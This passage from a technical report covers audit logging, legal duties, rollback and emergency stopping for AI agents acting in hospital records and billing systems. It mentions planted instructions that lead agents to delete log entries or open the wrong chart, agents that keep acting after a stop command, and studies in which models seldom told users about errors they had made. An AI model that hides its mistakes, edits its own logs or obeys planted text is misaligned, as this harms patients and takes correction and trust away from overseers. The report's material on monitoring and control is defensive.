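| Potassium of 3.1, written as 31 | 31 | (100 × 7 + 31) mod 997 = 731 | 731 |
| Dose of 40 | 40 (later 20) | (731 × 7 + 40) mod 997 = 172 | 152 |
| Signature of physician 417 | 417 | (172 × 7 + 417) mod 997 = 624 | 484 |

Changing the dose also changes the final fingerprint, from 624 to 484. A forger could easily find another set of entries that produces 624 with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a match with SHA-256.

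A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after changing an entry, and the new chain will look valid. The hospital therefore has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system with different administrators. If it does so every hour, a forger can alter at most the last hour's entries without detection. The core program of the Five-Plane design produces tamper-evident records of this general kind, and they worked as intended in the design's own tests. But no chain can reveal an entry that was false when the connector wrote it, or an action that nobody logged.

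The agent must not be able to edit its own log. An attacker could plant an instruction to delete entries, and an agent tidying up after a failed task might delete them without any attacker. The connector should write the entries from the requests it actually sends, instead of leaving this to the model, because the model's description of its own actions can be wrong. The account used to write the log should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

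If the connector logs an order only after the EHR replies, a crash between sending and logging leaves the order out of the connector's log. The connector should instead write one entry before it sends the order and another when the reply arrives. If the second entry is missing, staff know to check the EHR. If the log server is down, the connector should hold any change to a live system.

### Patient data in the logs

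Logs for AI agents contain more patient data than ordinary access logs, because the prompts and traces they record include the text the model read. A trace of the discharge task might contain the patient's notes, her medicines and a letter from her insurer. If a hospital keeps every trace indefinitely, it accumulates a second, less organised copy of its medical records.

IHE recommends recording as little as possible. Its minimal AuditEvent contains identifiers instead of names and search terms instead of results. Such an entry is safer but still sensitive, since a search for one patient's HIV test reveals something even without the result. When a request involves several patients, IHE advises a separate entry for each, so that a report for one patient doesn't expose the others. It also treats reading the audit log as an event to log.

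Access tokens need the same care, because anyone who finds a working token in a log could use it to open the chart. When the software can't read a token's contents, IHE recommends keeping no more than its last 32 characters, which are enough to link log entries for actions that used the same token.

Minimal logging makes errors harder to investigate. IHE suggests that investigators can repeat a search to see what it originally returned, allowing for changes since then. This works for a potassium result on a server that keeps old versions, but less well for a faxed letter that software converted to text, because a newer version of the software may convert it differently. Rerunning the model can't replace a log either, because it may output a different dose.

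A hospital can store an agent's audit log separately from its full traces. The audit log keeps identifiers and version numbers for years. The full traces go into encrypted storage for a short period, perhaps 90 days, and only a few safety and privacy staff can open them. When someone reports an error, those staff preserve the trace for that task. The storage period has to be long enough for people to discover errors. An insurer may take months to dispute a claim, so traces of claims may need to be kept longer than traces of routine bookings.

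### What US law requires

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to hospitals and business associates (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*), so it also covers a company that handles electronic PHI to run an agent for a hospital. Its audit standard requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic PHI (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user (KFMC, *45 CFR 164.312 Technical Safeguards*). An agent that shares a physician's login undermines that requirement, although the rule predates such agents and doesn't mention them.

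The rule doesn't list which data a log must contain or how often staff must review it. Each organisation decides this from its own risk analysis, according to a document hosted by the security company Ordr. A hospital could therefore leave out the model version and still comply. The government explainer *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* isn't binding, but it is more specific about agents. It says that typical advice is to keep logs that tie each AI request to a user, an agent and an organisation.

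HIPAA sets no clear retention period for raw logs, but it requires hospitals to keep security documentation for six years, including records of any action or review that it says they must document. Many organisations keep audit logs for the same period to be safe. This is reasonable for the minimal audit log but not for full traces.

HHS proposed a stricter version in January 2025, in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. The proposal, which is not yet law, would require organisations to monitor activity in real time for signs of unauthorised access. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now lists it as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA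 Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) says the new date suggests HHS still intends to finish the rule, but notes that such dates are only projections.

Record vendors have objected to other parts of the proposal. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the EHR Association complains that the encryption and password requirements refer to outside standards without naming them.

### What EU law requires

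The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The supplier and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An agent counts as high-risk if it sorts emergency patients by urgency, or if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Software that proposes a drug dose may well be such a device, but an agent that only books visits probably isn't.

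As adopted, the Act applied these duties to uses such as emergency triage from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A hospital should confirm the dates in force before signing a contract that depends on them.

The European Health Data Space regulation of 2025 requires EHR systems themselves to include a logging component that records who accessed a patient's data, which categories they accessed, when, and where the data came from. The requirement takes effect in March 2029 for systems that handle patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for those that handle laboratory results and discharge reports. The discharge agent uses data from both groups. The required fields would show that someone read the potassium result, but they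 don't include the model version or the reason for the dose.

Standards for combining the two sets of duties are at an early stage. HL7 Austria's *EUAITransparencyIG* (2026) includes an AuditEvent template for AI actions, but the guide is a draft (version 0.1.0, June 2026).

### Reviewing the logs

Nobody can read all of these entries. Tasks in the tests by Liu and colleagues averaged 27 calls each. At that rate, one discharge produces 54 entries if the connector and the EHR each log every call, and 40 discharges a day produce 2,160.

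Privacy staff usually examine a chart's log after a complaint, or rely on software that flags suspicious patterns, such as an employee opening a colleague's chart. IHE gives the examples of an unusual number of searches at strange hours and searches for a well-known patient. Some of these patterns are less useful for agents. An agent that monitors laboratory results overnight makes many searches at strange hours because that is its job. A hospital needs different rules for it:

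| Pattern | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The EHR has an entry with no match in the connector's log | Someone used the agent's token elsewhere |
| The agent looked up a patient outside its task | A wrong chart or a planted instruction |
| The agent fetched identifiers for a task that needs none | Silent reading of PHI |
| The physician signed two seconds after opening the draft | Approval without reading |
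| The number of calls per task suddenly doubled | A loop, or a change in the model |

A log is of little use if nobody acts on it. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle a case with HHS. From April 2011 to April 2012, someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated physician's office to open patients' records every day, affecting 80,000 people. HHS found that the group had not regularly reviewed its records of system activity, even though its own risk analyses had identified the danger for years.

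Detection is still slow. IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches put the average time to identify and contain a health care breach at 279 days. That figure mostly reflects attacks on whole organisations and includes containment time, so it doesn't predict how long a faulty agent would go unnoticed. But delay matters more with an agent because it repeats a mistake quickly. An agent that prepares 40 discharges a day would complete 11,160 in 279 days.

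A hospital can use fictional patient charts to measure how long it takes to notice improper access, without affecting real patients. Security staff open one of these charts through the agent's account when no task requires it, then count the hours until someone raises an alarm. If nobody does, the review process misses this kind of access.

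## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Once someone raises an alarm, staff have to stop the agent, repair what it changed and look after any patient it affected. Restoring last night's backup can fix an overwritten office file, but in a working hospital it would usually do more damage than the agent did.

### Why restoring a backup rarely works

Suppose an agent makes an error at 09:00 and staff find it at 11:00. Restoring the record database to its 08:59 state would remove the error, but it would also erase two hours of notes, results and drug orders from every ward. A nurse checking whether a patient had received a morning dose would find no entry and might give it again.

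Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, reproduced this problem with text files. They made a legitimate edit after an agent's edit, then restored the saved copy. The legitimate edit disappeared in all eight tests. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the legitimate edit in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits touched the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

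Restoring a backup also can't retract anything that has already left the database. By 11:00 the pharmacy has the order and the patient has a text message about her appointment. After a restore, the pharmacy would be filling an order that was no longer in the EHR.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly reversing an agent's change. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the agent's account must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An unopened draft order can meet all three, but a signed order can't once the pharmacy has received it.

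Staff therefore need to choose between erasing, correcting and compensating. Erasing removes an entry completely and suits a draft that nobody has used. Correcting keeps the wrong entry, marks it as wrong and adds the right one. Compensating is for effects that no change to the record can reverse, such as tablets the patient has swallowed.

### Health records

Hospitals that take Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, must keep medical records for at least five years, so they correct signed entries instead of erasing them. If an agent has overwritten a good entry, software can fetch the earlier version from the FHIR server's history and save it as the newest one. The agent's version stays in the history, where investigators can find it.

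An entry that should never have existed has no correct earlier version to restore, so staff change its status. HL7 defines three statuses for a prescription that ends early. "Cancelled" means that someone withdrew it before the patient received any doses, and "stopped" means that someone halted it partway. "Entered-in-error" means that the prescription was a mistake, but the patient may still have taken some doses. Software that hides every order marked "entered-in-error" could hide the reason for a high potassium level. The nurse's record of giving the tablets must also stay unchanged, because she did give them.

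Changing an order's status in the EHR doesn't guarantee that the change reaches other systems. In HL7 version 2, the EHR sends the pharmacy system a cancellation request with the code `CA`. The pharmacy system replies `CR` if it has cancelled the order or `UC` if it can't, perhaps because the drug has already gone to the ward. Cancellation requests to community pharmacies use a different message, CancelRx, and the pharmacy can also refuse. A connector should report an order as cancelled only after it receives a reply confirming the cancellation.

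Documents are harder to recall. If the hospital has sent a discharge summary with a wrong diagnosis to the patient's family doctor, it can send a new version marked as replacing the old one. Phoning the doctor is safer when the error is dangerous, because the doctor's software may file the two versions side by side and someone may already have copied the wrong diagnosis into another chart.

Patients can also ask for corrections. Under HIPAA, a hospital has 60 days to act on a request and can extend this once by up to 30 days. If it agrees to the amendment, it must link it to the affected entries and make reasonable efforts to inform people the patient names and others who may have relied on the wrong information in ways that harm the patient. The rule doesn't require the hospital to delete the original entry.

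### Appointments

Cancelling a visit that an agent booked by mistake is simple if staff catch it early. The clerk sets the appointment to "cancelled" or "entered-in-error", frees the slot and notifies the clinic's other systems. The choice of status matters because a hospital that counts late cancellations against patients shouldn't count one the patient didn't make.

Cancelling an appointment is much harder to reverse than booking one. If an agent cancels a patient's cardiology visit and another patient takes the slot, restoring the old appointment would double-book the clinic or displace the new patient. The hospital can only compensate by finding another slot or adding an extra one. Booking and cancelling therefore belong in different risk tiers, even though they are opposite operations in the software.

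A hospital cannot recover an appointment slot after its time has passed. If an agent reserves Tuesday at 10:00 for the wrong patient and staff notice on Wednesday, the clinic has lost that half hour and another patient has waited longer. The hospital also cannot unsend the appointment notice. It can send a correction, but the patient may have read only one of the messages or already arranged time off work.

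### Claims and payments

Billing staff can delete or correct a claim that hasn't left the hospital. After submission, they have to send another claim that refers to the first. A replacement claim corrects details such as a code or a date. If a claim was filed under the wrong patient, the hospital sends a void, which cancels it, and then files a new original claim for the right patient. Replacements and voids both include the insurer's number for the first claim. The insurer usually has to finish processing that claim before it accepts either, so staff who find an error the day after submission may have to wait to correct it.

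Staff have limited time to correct a claim billed for the wrong patient. Medicare generally accepts a claim for one calendar year after the service, and many private insurers allow only a few months. If staff discover the mistake late, they may have to refund one insurer without being able to bill the correct patient's insurer.

When an insurer takes back a payment, it often subtracts the amount from a later payment, which mostly covers other patients' claims. Form 835 shows the reversal, but if the hospital's matching software misses it, those patients' accounts appear underpaid.

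US law requires a hospital to report and return a Medicare or Medicaid overpayment within 60 days of identifying it. Since January 2025, Medicare's rule has allowed a hospital to suspend that deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates related overpayments in good faith. The rule covers overpayments from the past six years, and a hospital that knowingly keeps the money can be liable under the False Claims Act. An agent makes such investigations more likely because whatever caused one wrong claim has probably affected others.

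Money the hospital has paid out is harder to recover. Nacha, which writes the rules for US bank-to-bank payments, allows a sender to reverse a payment within five banking days after settlement, but only for a few errors, including a duplicate payment or a wrong recipient. The reversal can fail if the recipient has already emptied the account, and the hospital then has to pursue the recipient for the money.

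### The discharge agent acts on the wrong patient

Suppose the hospital gave the discharge agent the general tool `fhir_create`, which lets the model choose the patient. The agent reads a potassium level of 3.1 in patient 123's chart, but creates the order, the follow-up visit and the claim under patient 132, who has a similar name, weak kidneys and a normal potassium level of 4.4. The physician signs the order without noticing the mistake.

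| Found after | What staff can undo, and who does it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | The nurse holds the tablets and the physician cancels the order. A clerk cancels the visit, and billing staff delete the draft claim. | Patient 132 has a confusing text message. Patient 123 gets her potassium slightly late. |
| One day | A clerk can still cancel the visit, and billing staff can still delete the claim if nobody has released it. The physician marks the order as entered in error. | Patient 132 has taken the tablets and needs an urgent blood test and a heart tracing. Patient 123 may have gone home untreated. |
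| Thirty days | Billing staff void the paid claim and file one for patient 123. Records staff correct both charts and send corrected copies. | Any harm from the tablets has already happened. Patient 123 has missed her follow-up visit, and other providers may have relied on the wrong diagnosis. |

At ten minutes, the first step should be to phone the nurse, because she may give the tablets before she reads a cancellation message. The other steps can wait a few minutes.

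After a day, the most urgent problem may be that patient 123 still has untreated low potassium. No log of the agent's changes would show this, and undoing every entry under patient 132 would tidy both charts but leave patient 123 at risk. The physician has to contact her, repeat the test and decide on treatment again, because yesterday's result no longer justifies today's dose.

At thirty days, most of the work falls to the billing, records and privacy staff. If the error exposed a patient's information to the wrong person or insurer, privacy staff must assess whether it counts as a breach under HIPAA. If it does, the hospital must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach.

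### Saving what each step will need

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works had any rollback mechanism. It recommends linking each external action to the records that justified it. With these links, if the laboratory withdraws a potassium result, the hospital can find every order that relied on it.

Before each write, the connector should save the earlier state, or note that there was none, and stop if it can't. After the write, it should save the identifiers that the other systems return. The undo should be conditional, so that it frees a slot only if nobody has changed the appointment since the agent booked it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this approach on a small database. Their conditional undo reversed the agent's change and left other rows alone. When someone had since changed the same row, it kept the newer value.

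*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task one identifier across every system it touches, which a hospital's logs also need. The orchestrator could then reverse a whole task by restoring saved versions where a system keeps them and using compensating actions elsewhere. The proposal also requires that undoing one agent's work leave another agent's work intact, which rules out restoring a whole chart to an earlier version.

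Database designers call a chain of steps with a compensating action for each a saga. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the idea to agents and builds each compensating action from the step's saved inputs and outputs. For the discharge, the connector could store this:

| Agent's step | Saved details | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Submit the potassium order | Order number and patient | Cancel the order, and check whether the patient has had a dose |
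| 2. Book the visit | Appointment number, and the slot's earlier version | Cancel the visit and free the slot |
| 3. Order a blood test for that visit | Test order number | Cancel the test |
| 4. Notify the patient | Message number | Send a correction once staff have settled the booking |
| 5. Prepare the claim | Draft number | Delete the draft, or void the claim if it has gone |

A saga normally runs these actions from the last step to the first. If the connector cancelled the visit before the blood test, the test could be left without a visit. But a strictly reversed sequence would cancel the potassium order last, when it should be cancelled first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reverses the sequence only where one step depends on another. The potassium order doesn't depend on the visit, so a connector using this method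 can cancel it immediately.

If their system can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. A hospital should change this setting so that its connector assumes there are side effects and alerts a person. Compensating actions also need their own checks, because they can introduce new errors, such as cancelling the wrong order. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

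### Holding back what nobody can recall

A transaction groups several steps so that they take effect together or not at all. The connector prepares the steps, checks them as a group, and only then carries out the ones it can't undo, such as sending a message. This may delay the message, but that is better than sending one that requires an apology.

*Atomix* is a system of this kind. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, divide actions into three groups. Changes that the system can store privately wait until the end. Reversible outside actions, such as a hotel reservation, happen at once, and the system cancels them if the task fails. Irreversible actions, such as emails, wait until the whole group has passed. The researchers ran workflows that should have ended without sending a message, 500 times for each method:

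| Method | Messages that escaped |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| *Atomix* | 0 |
| *Atomix*, with the message wrongly classed | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so *Atomix* didn't succeed by blocking everything. Two older techniques matched its score but needed more code for each tool. The last row shows a risk for hospitals, because the protection depends on someone classifying each action correctly.

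People find it difficult to classify tools by how reversible their effects are. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible. One of them reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI assistant. The new ratings matched 75 of the original labels and were more severe than 67 of the other 73. Waghmare and Sufi treat any tool without a label as irreversible, which is a sensible default for a hospital. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* likewise requires explicit permission for any action that has no compensating step.

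Delay can harm patients in a way that it doesn't harm travelers booking a trip. If the potassium order had to wait for the claim so that both could go in one transaction, the patient would go untreated in the meantime. The order should be its own transaction, and the appointment and its notice should be another. The hospital can hold the notice for 15 minutes after the booking with almost no harm, and hold the claim until the next day.

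Delaying an agent's actions until they are checked takes little computing time. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) kept an agent's local changes in a private copy and queued its outgoing actions until the whole task passed a check. The system stopped all 45 test workflows that broke a rule across several steps, compared with 14 for existing kinds of defence. Discarding the local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, but this covers only changes that had not left the private copy. None of the tests used hospital tasks.

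A physician could also see how an action would be undone before she approves it. *POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence in advance and presents it for inspection. For the potassium order, the approval screen might show that the pharmacy can cancel the order until the nurse gives the tablets, and that afterwards the patient would need a blood test.

### Whether agents can repair their own errors

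Current models are bad at cleaning up after themselves. For *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in customer service, office and personal-app tasks. They restored the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue from there, in 5,760 runs. A recovery was complete if the model fixed the error, finished the task and, where there was a user, told the user what had happened.

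The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a repair plan. Telling most models that an error existed, or even where it was, made almost no difference. Some of the errors could not be fixed, but even on the customer service and office errors with a proven fix, the best model completed only 54% with a plan. GPT-6.1-sol used 21 model calls for each of those recoveries, counting failed attempts, and Llama-3.3-70B used 415.

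Agents also often failed to tell the user about the error. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol reported it in 74% of customer service runs, and no other model reported it in more than 6%. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. A hospital therefore can't treat a completed discharge as evidence that the agent has repaired an earlier mistake.

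Fixed recovery code does better in some tests. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in a retail test, *Atomix* finished 17 of 30 tasks with no leftover effects. Restoring checkpoints achieved 16, effectively a tie, while six other methods achieved between 0% and 7%. Real hospital systems should fail far less often, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the completion rates.

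Perera and colleagues tested an agent that had booked two flights when the third booking failed, so it had to cancel the first two. Their system succeeded in two of three attempts, using 189,000 tokens (word fragments that a model processes) and 74 seconds. Two ordinary agents failed every time, and every method, including theirs, failed every time when they switched to GPT-5.4. There were too few attempts to rank the methods reliably, but the results give no reason to expect a stronger model to solve the problem. In these tests their system also relied on a language model to find the compensating actions, whereas a hospital has few enough write tools to define each tool's compensating action by hand.

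Recovery is harder when nobody knows whether an action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting actions succeed but removing the confirmation. Two small models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Retrying without checking duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. Idempotency keys eliminated duplicates on the three services that supported them, but lowered the overall duplication rate only to 45% because most services did not support them. *Agent libOS* blocks automatic retries after an unknown outcome until it has evidence of what happened. The same rule should apply to an undo, since the confirmation of a cancellation can also be lost.

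### Why an agent can act after a stop command

A stop button usually tells the orchestrator to start no new steps, but work it has already sent out may continue. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls in six popular agent frameworks. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Whether this happened depended on technical details that a hospital administrator would never see. In three of the frameworks, for example, the same tool stopped cleanly if its developer had written it in a form that Python can interrupt.

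*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar failure. Its developers interrupted a 30-second command and immediately received the message "aborted before completion", but in all three tries the command ran to the end and took effect. According to *Airlock* (2026), CrewAI has no stop function, only limits on time and the number of steps, and in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue after a cancellation.

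Pausing for approval can fail in the same way. Five of Khan's six frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. The discharge agent's potassium order could be waiting for a physician's signature while its booking goes through and the patient receives a notice. If the physician then rejects the order because it names the wrong patient, the notice will already have been sent. This may be rare in practice, since the models tended to make changes one at a time in ordinary customer service tasks.

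Revoking an agent's token is necessary but may not stop the agent immediately, since some servers accept a revoked token until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes tokens that include a record of the token they came from, so that revoking an agent's token also disables any tokens derived from it that the agent has passed to others. This makes the check on every request slower.

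A queued job may not need the agent's token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an operator receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end. But a message the agent sent earlier is still in another system's queue, and that system later acts on it. In a hospital, the message could be a claim waiting for the nightly batch or an appointment change in the interface between two systems.

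In their simulated tests, neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing its authority at the source prevented such late effects. They stopped only when the receiving system also refused work from that task. Khan's similar remedy is to make every change pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate added about a millisecond to each write and blocked every failure he had measured, as long as the agent could not bypass it. The connector is the natural place for this gate, but a gate there can't block a claim already in the billing system's queue.

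### A procedure for stopping

A hospital can combine these measures in one procedure:

1. Block the agent's writes at the connector. This takes effect at once and doesn't depend on the model or the framework.
2. Revoke its access and refresh tokens, including any it passed to other agents, and suspend its registration so that it can't obtain new ones.
3. Cancel or hold its queued work in every system, including scheduled jobs, automatic retries, unsent messages and claims waiting for a batch.
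4. Search the logs by task and by account, and list everything the agent changed.
5. Ask each receiving system what it accepted, and record a missing answer as "unknown".
6. Give the remaining work to named members of staff.

The fifth step guards against a false sense of safety. Zhu and Wang's method has three possible outcomes: the agent's authority has ended, it hasn't, or its status is unknown. A timeout never counts as evidence that the authority has ended. If the messaging service doesn't reply, staff should assume that the patient may have received the notice.

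Staff should stop only what the problem affects. If one discharge has gone wrong because of a planted instruction, they can stop that task. If a new model version is misreading laboratory results, they have to stop every task that uses it. A scheduling agent that also works for other departments can often continue, as long as it refuses jobs from the stopped agent. In an emergency, it is better to stop too much than too little, even if clerks have to book visits by hand for an hour.

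An abrupt stop can leave a job half done. An agent that moves an appointment by cancelling the old slot and then booking a new one may stop between the two, and the patient ends up with no visit. The connector should therefore compare what the agent did with what the task required. For the wrong-patient case, the list for staff might look like this:

```
Task discharge-8841, stopped at 09:17
DONE      Potassium order 5520, patient 132, pharmacy notified
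DONE      Follow-up visit 7714, patient 132
UNKNOWN   Text message about visit 7714, no delivery receipt
DRAFT     Claim 3306, patient 132
MISSING   Potassium order, follow-up visit and claim for patient 123
```

Ordinary code, not the agent, should produce this list from the logs and the task's checklist. Staff then make the corrections under their own accounts, because the agent's access has to stay closed. The nurse and the physician handle the potassium orders first, a clerk handles the visits, and billing staff handle the claim. Each item stays open until someone has confirmed the result in the relevant system or spoken to the patient.

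## Specified controls and implemented controls

Staff can't be sure a stop procedure works until they have run it against a working agent and timed it. Every other control on the discharge agent also needs testing. For example, a policy can forbid the agent to sign its own orders while the EHR's settings allow it, and staff may not notice until the agent signs one.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a control works can be sorted into four grades. The table applies them to the rule that the discharge agent can't sign its own potassium orders.

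| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | A policy, standard, paper or product page describes the control | The hospital's policy reserves signing for physicians |
| Configured | The settings of the running system include it | An export of the agent's role contains no permission to sign |
| Tested | Someone tried to defeat it and recorded the result | In a test copy of the EHR, the agent's account tries to sign a draft and the EHR refuses |
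| Shown to work in live use | Records from the live system show it working | The live EHR refuses the same attempt on a fictional patient and logs the refusal |

A grade applies to one control in one system at one time. If an EHR upgrade adds signing to a standard role, this control drops from the fourth grade to the first. Laboratory prototypes are hard to grade because they can pass every test without any hospital having configured them. A hospital that installs one has to repeat the tests with its own settings.

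The Ontario hospital's policy against personal email addresses existed only on paper, since nothing enforced it when the physician joined the meeting group.

Most of the controls described in earlier sections have reached the third grade, but only in a laboratory:

| Control | Strongest evidence | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Kahani and colleagues' monitor for the sequence of steps | Tested on four agents | A trial on a hospital's own orders |
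| Khan's gate for stopping late actions | Tested on six agent frameworks | A trial with real appointment and billing queues |
| Lee, Banerjee and Lee's gate on the identity tool | Tested on recorded calls about synthetic patients | A trial on charts with names in the notes |
| The Five-Plane design | Tested for the core program, written down for the rest | A full system with a live agent |
| The read-only limit on OpenAI's Epic plugin | Written down in the product's documentation | Attempts to make the plugin write |
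| ChatEHR's gateway and session limits | Configured in a tool that staff use | Attempts to get around them |
| The "guardrails" on Epic's Agent Factory | Written down | A list of them, then tests |

Human review comes closest to the fourth grade because researchers have measured it on dictated notes and draft replies to patients, though neither case involved an agent that could act in the record.

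### Nine agents at a healthcare technology company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) gives a rare account of security controls on agents that a company was already using. The nine agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives an agent a command line and lets it install software and rewrite its own instructions. Maiti is a vice-president at Commure, a health technology company, and also runs nFactor Technologies.

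The design has four layers. A sandbox confines each agent, a credential proxy keeps keys away from it, a network rule limits where it can send data, and a set of prompts tells the model which text to trust. In the abstract, Maiti describes the architecture as "developed and deployed" for the nine agents. Maiti later calls the version with all four layers the "current migration target". That version depends on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, but the agents were still running on ordinary virtual machines.

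| Control | On the virtual machines by March 2026 | Planned for Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate user accounts | A sandbox that filters each agent's requests to the operating system |
| Keys and passwords | Files with restricted permissions | A proxy, so that the agent holds no keys |
| Outbound traffic | Filtering of website names, plus logging | A list of permitted destinations for each agent |
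| Defence against planted text | Five written rules in each agent's instructions | The rules, plus verified sender details and labels on untrusted text |
| Logging | Network traffic | Cloud and central logs |
| Checks for inconsistent settings | An audit on 11 March | Automated audits as part of the platform |

Only the written rules, which are part of the last of the four layers, had reached all nine agents. Maiti calls the fourth layer the most brittle because it depends on the model following instructions. The virtual machines' other controls count as configured. The Kubernetes design is written down, and Maiti has released its configuration files, so a hospital could install and test it.

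The audit produced four high-severity findings on three of the nine machines. One machine had 12 keys in a file that its command line loads at start-up, including credentials for a code repository and the language model service. Two findings concerned configuration files that any program on the machine could read, and the fourth was another exposed model key. The company fixed all four that day.

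Four medium-severity findings stayed open, all about the kind of settings files that hold credentials, on two of the same three machines. The proxy is supposed to make such files unnecessary, so it evidently wasn't protecting those machines.

The audit also found that two machines did not match the machine image, the template used to build them. According to Maiti's comparison of versions, the image of 16 February no longer kept keys in the start-up file. The two machines had keys there 23 days later. Either nobody had rebuilt them from the new image or someone had put the keys back.

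The repair may also have been incomplete. The audit software removed the keys from the files, saved backups and checked the result, but Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys. Unless a key is replaced, anyone who has already copied it can still use it, and the backups may contain it too.

Two of the paper's larger claims don't match its details. Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March, which is 36 days, and the paper dates from March. The agents may have been running before the first dated step. Maiti also claims to cover all eleven cases that Shapira and colleagues documented during two weeks of attacks on OpenClaw agents. The paper's table supports that claim for eight cases and partly for a ninth. Of the other two, one was a problem with the model's provider and one was helpful behaviour that needed no defence.

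Maiti pairs each of the eight attacks with the layer that should stop it, but gives no results from running the attacks against the design. The paper mentions testing the labels on untrusted text, but without figures.

The auditor was an AI agent with access to all nine machines. It found the exposed keys, removed them and confirmed its own work. Maiti acknowledges that this agent is the most valuable target in the fleet, and suggests using ordinary scanning software or separating the scanner from the program that makes repairs. A hospital should do both, because an attacker who controlled the agent could access every machine and report no problems.

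The agents' permitted destinations include a code repository, a project tracker and messaging services, but no EHR. The evidence therefore concerns a software company's internal agents and can't show whether the same controls would protect a patient's chart. The most useful result for a hospital is that the failures were ordinary and those keys could be read without a clever attack.

### Prototypes and production claims

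*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 31 August 2026) tests a broker that narrows an agent's permissions at each handover. The broker is about 160 lines of unreleased Python. It withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as attempts to widen a token's permissions or use a token after it had expired. It also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, but any sound signature check would do the same. The tests didn't involve a language model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to the frameworks they criticise.

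Both work for VotalAI, and they write that its commercial product, LLM Shield, applies the same principles in production. All of their security results come from the prototype broker. They describe the product's access controls but report no security tests of them. They also give some timings for the product, including about 190 milliseconds for a full check by its content-safety model.

Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered their tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these results suggest that developers who include it often get it wrong. The study wasn't specific to health care, and a hospital's internal servers may be better protected, but a hospital shouldn't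 assume so without testing them.

*From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026), a catalogue of agent designs for hospitals, mixes finished work and plans more thoroughly. It defines five roles for agents: answering questions, coordinating workflows, reconciling records, auditing and supporting decisions. Each task is assigned one of four risk tiers, and the top two require human oversight. All three authors work at Instil-it, a company in Hyderabad, India.

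| Built and run on synthetic records | What "would" happen in production |
|---|---|
| Python versions of the five roles | Agents would reach real EHR and billing systems through MCP servers |
| A simple policy engine that checks the risk tier | The engine would apply US, EU and Indian law to each request |
| A model that predicts which emergency patients are at high risk | The model and agents would run in protected hardware |
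| Labels that link tasks to rules | The system would log every tool call, model call and policy decision |

Papers sometimes describe specified controls as if they had been implemented. Dhar and colleagues write that their architecture "ensured" that protected health information stayed inside private networks, but their 12,369 triage records and 98,952 workflow records were synthetic and contained no such information.

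A label can also be mistaken for a control. In their data, a task that reconciles bills carries the tag `GOV_HIPAA_MIN_NECESSARY`, which names a legal duty, but another program has to withhold the fields that the agent doesn't need. Their rules treat submitting a claim as medium risk and flag it for escalation only if the task misses its deadline, while the production design mentions several approvers for some financial actions. A hospital that read only the design would expect a stricter check than the rules provide.

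### What hospital leaders report

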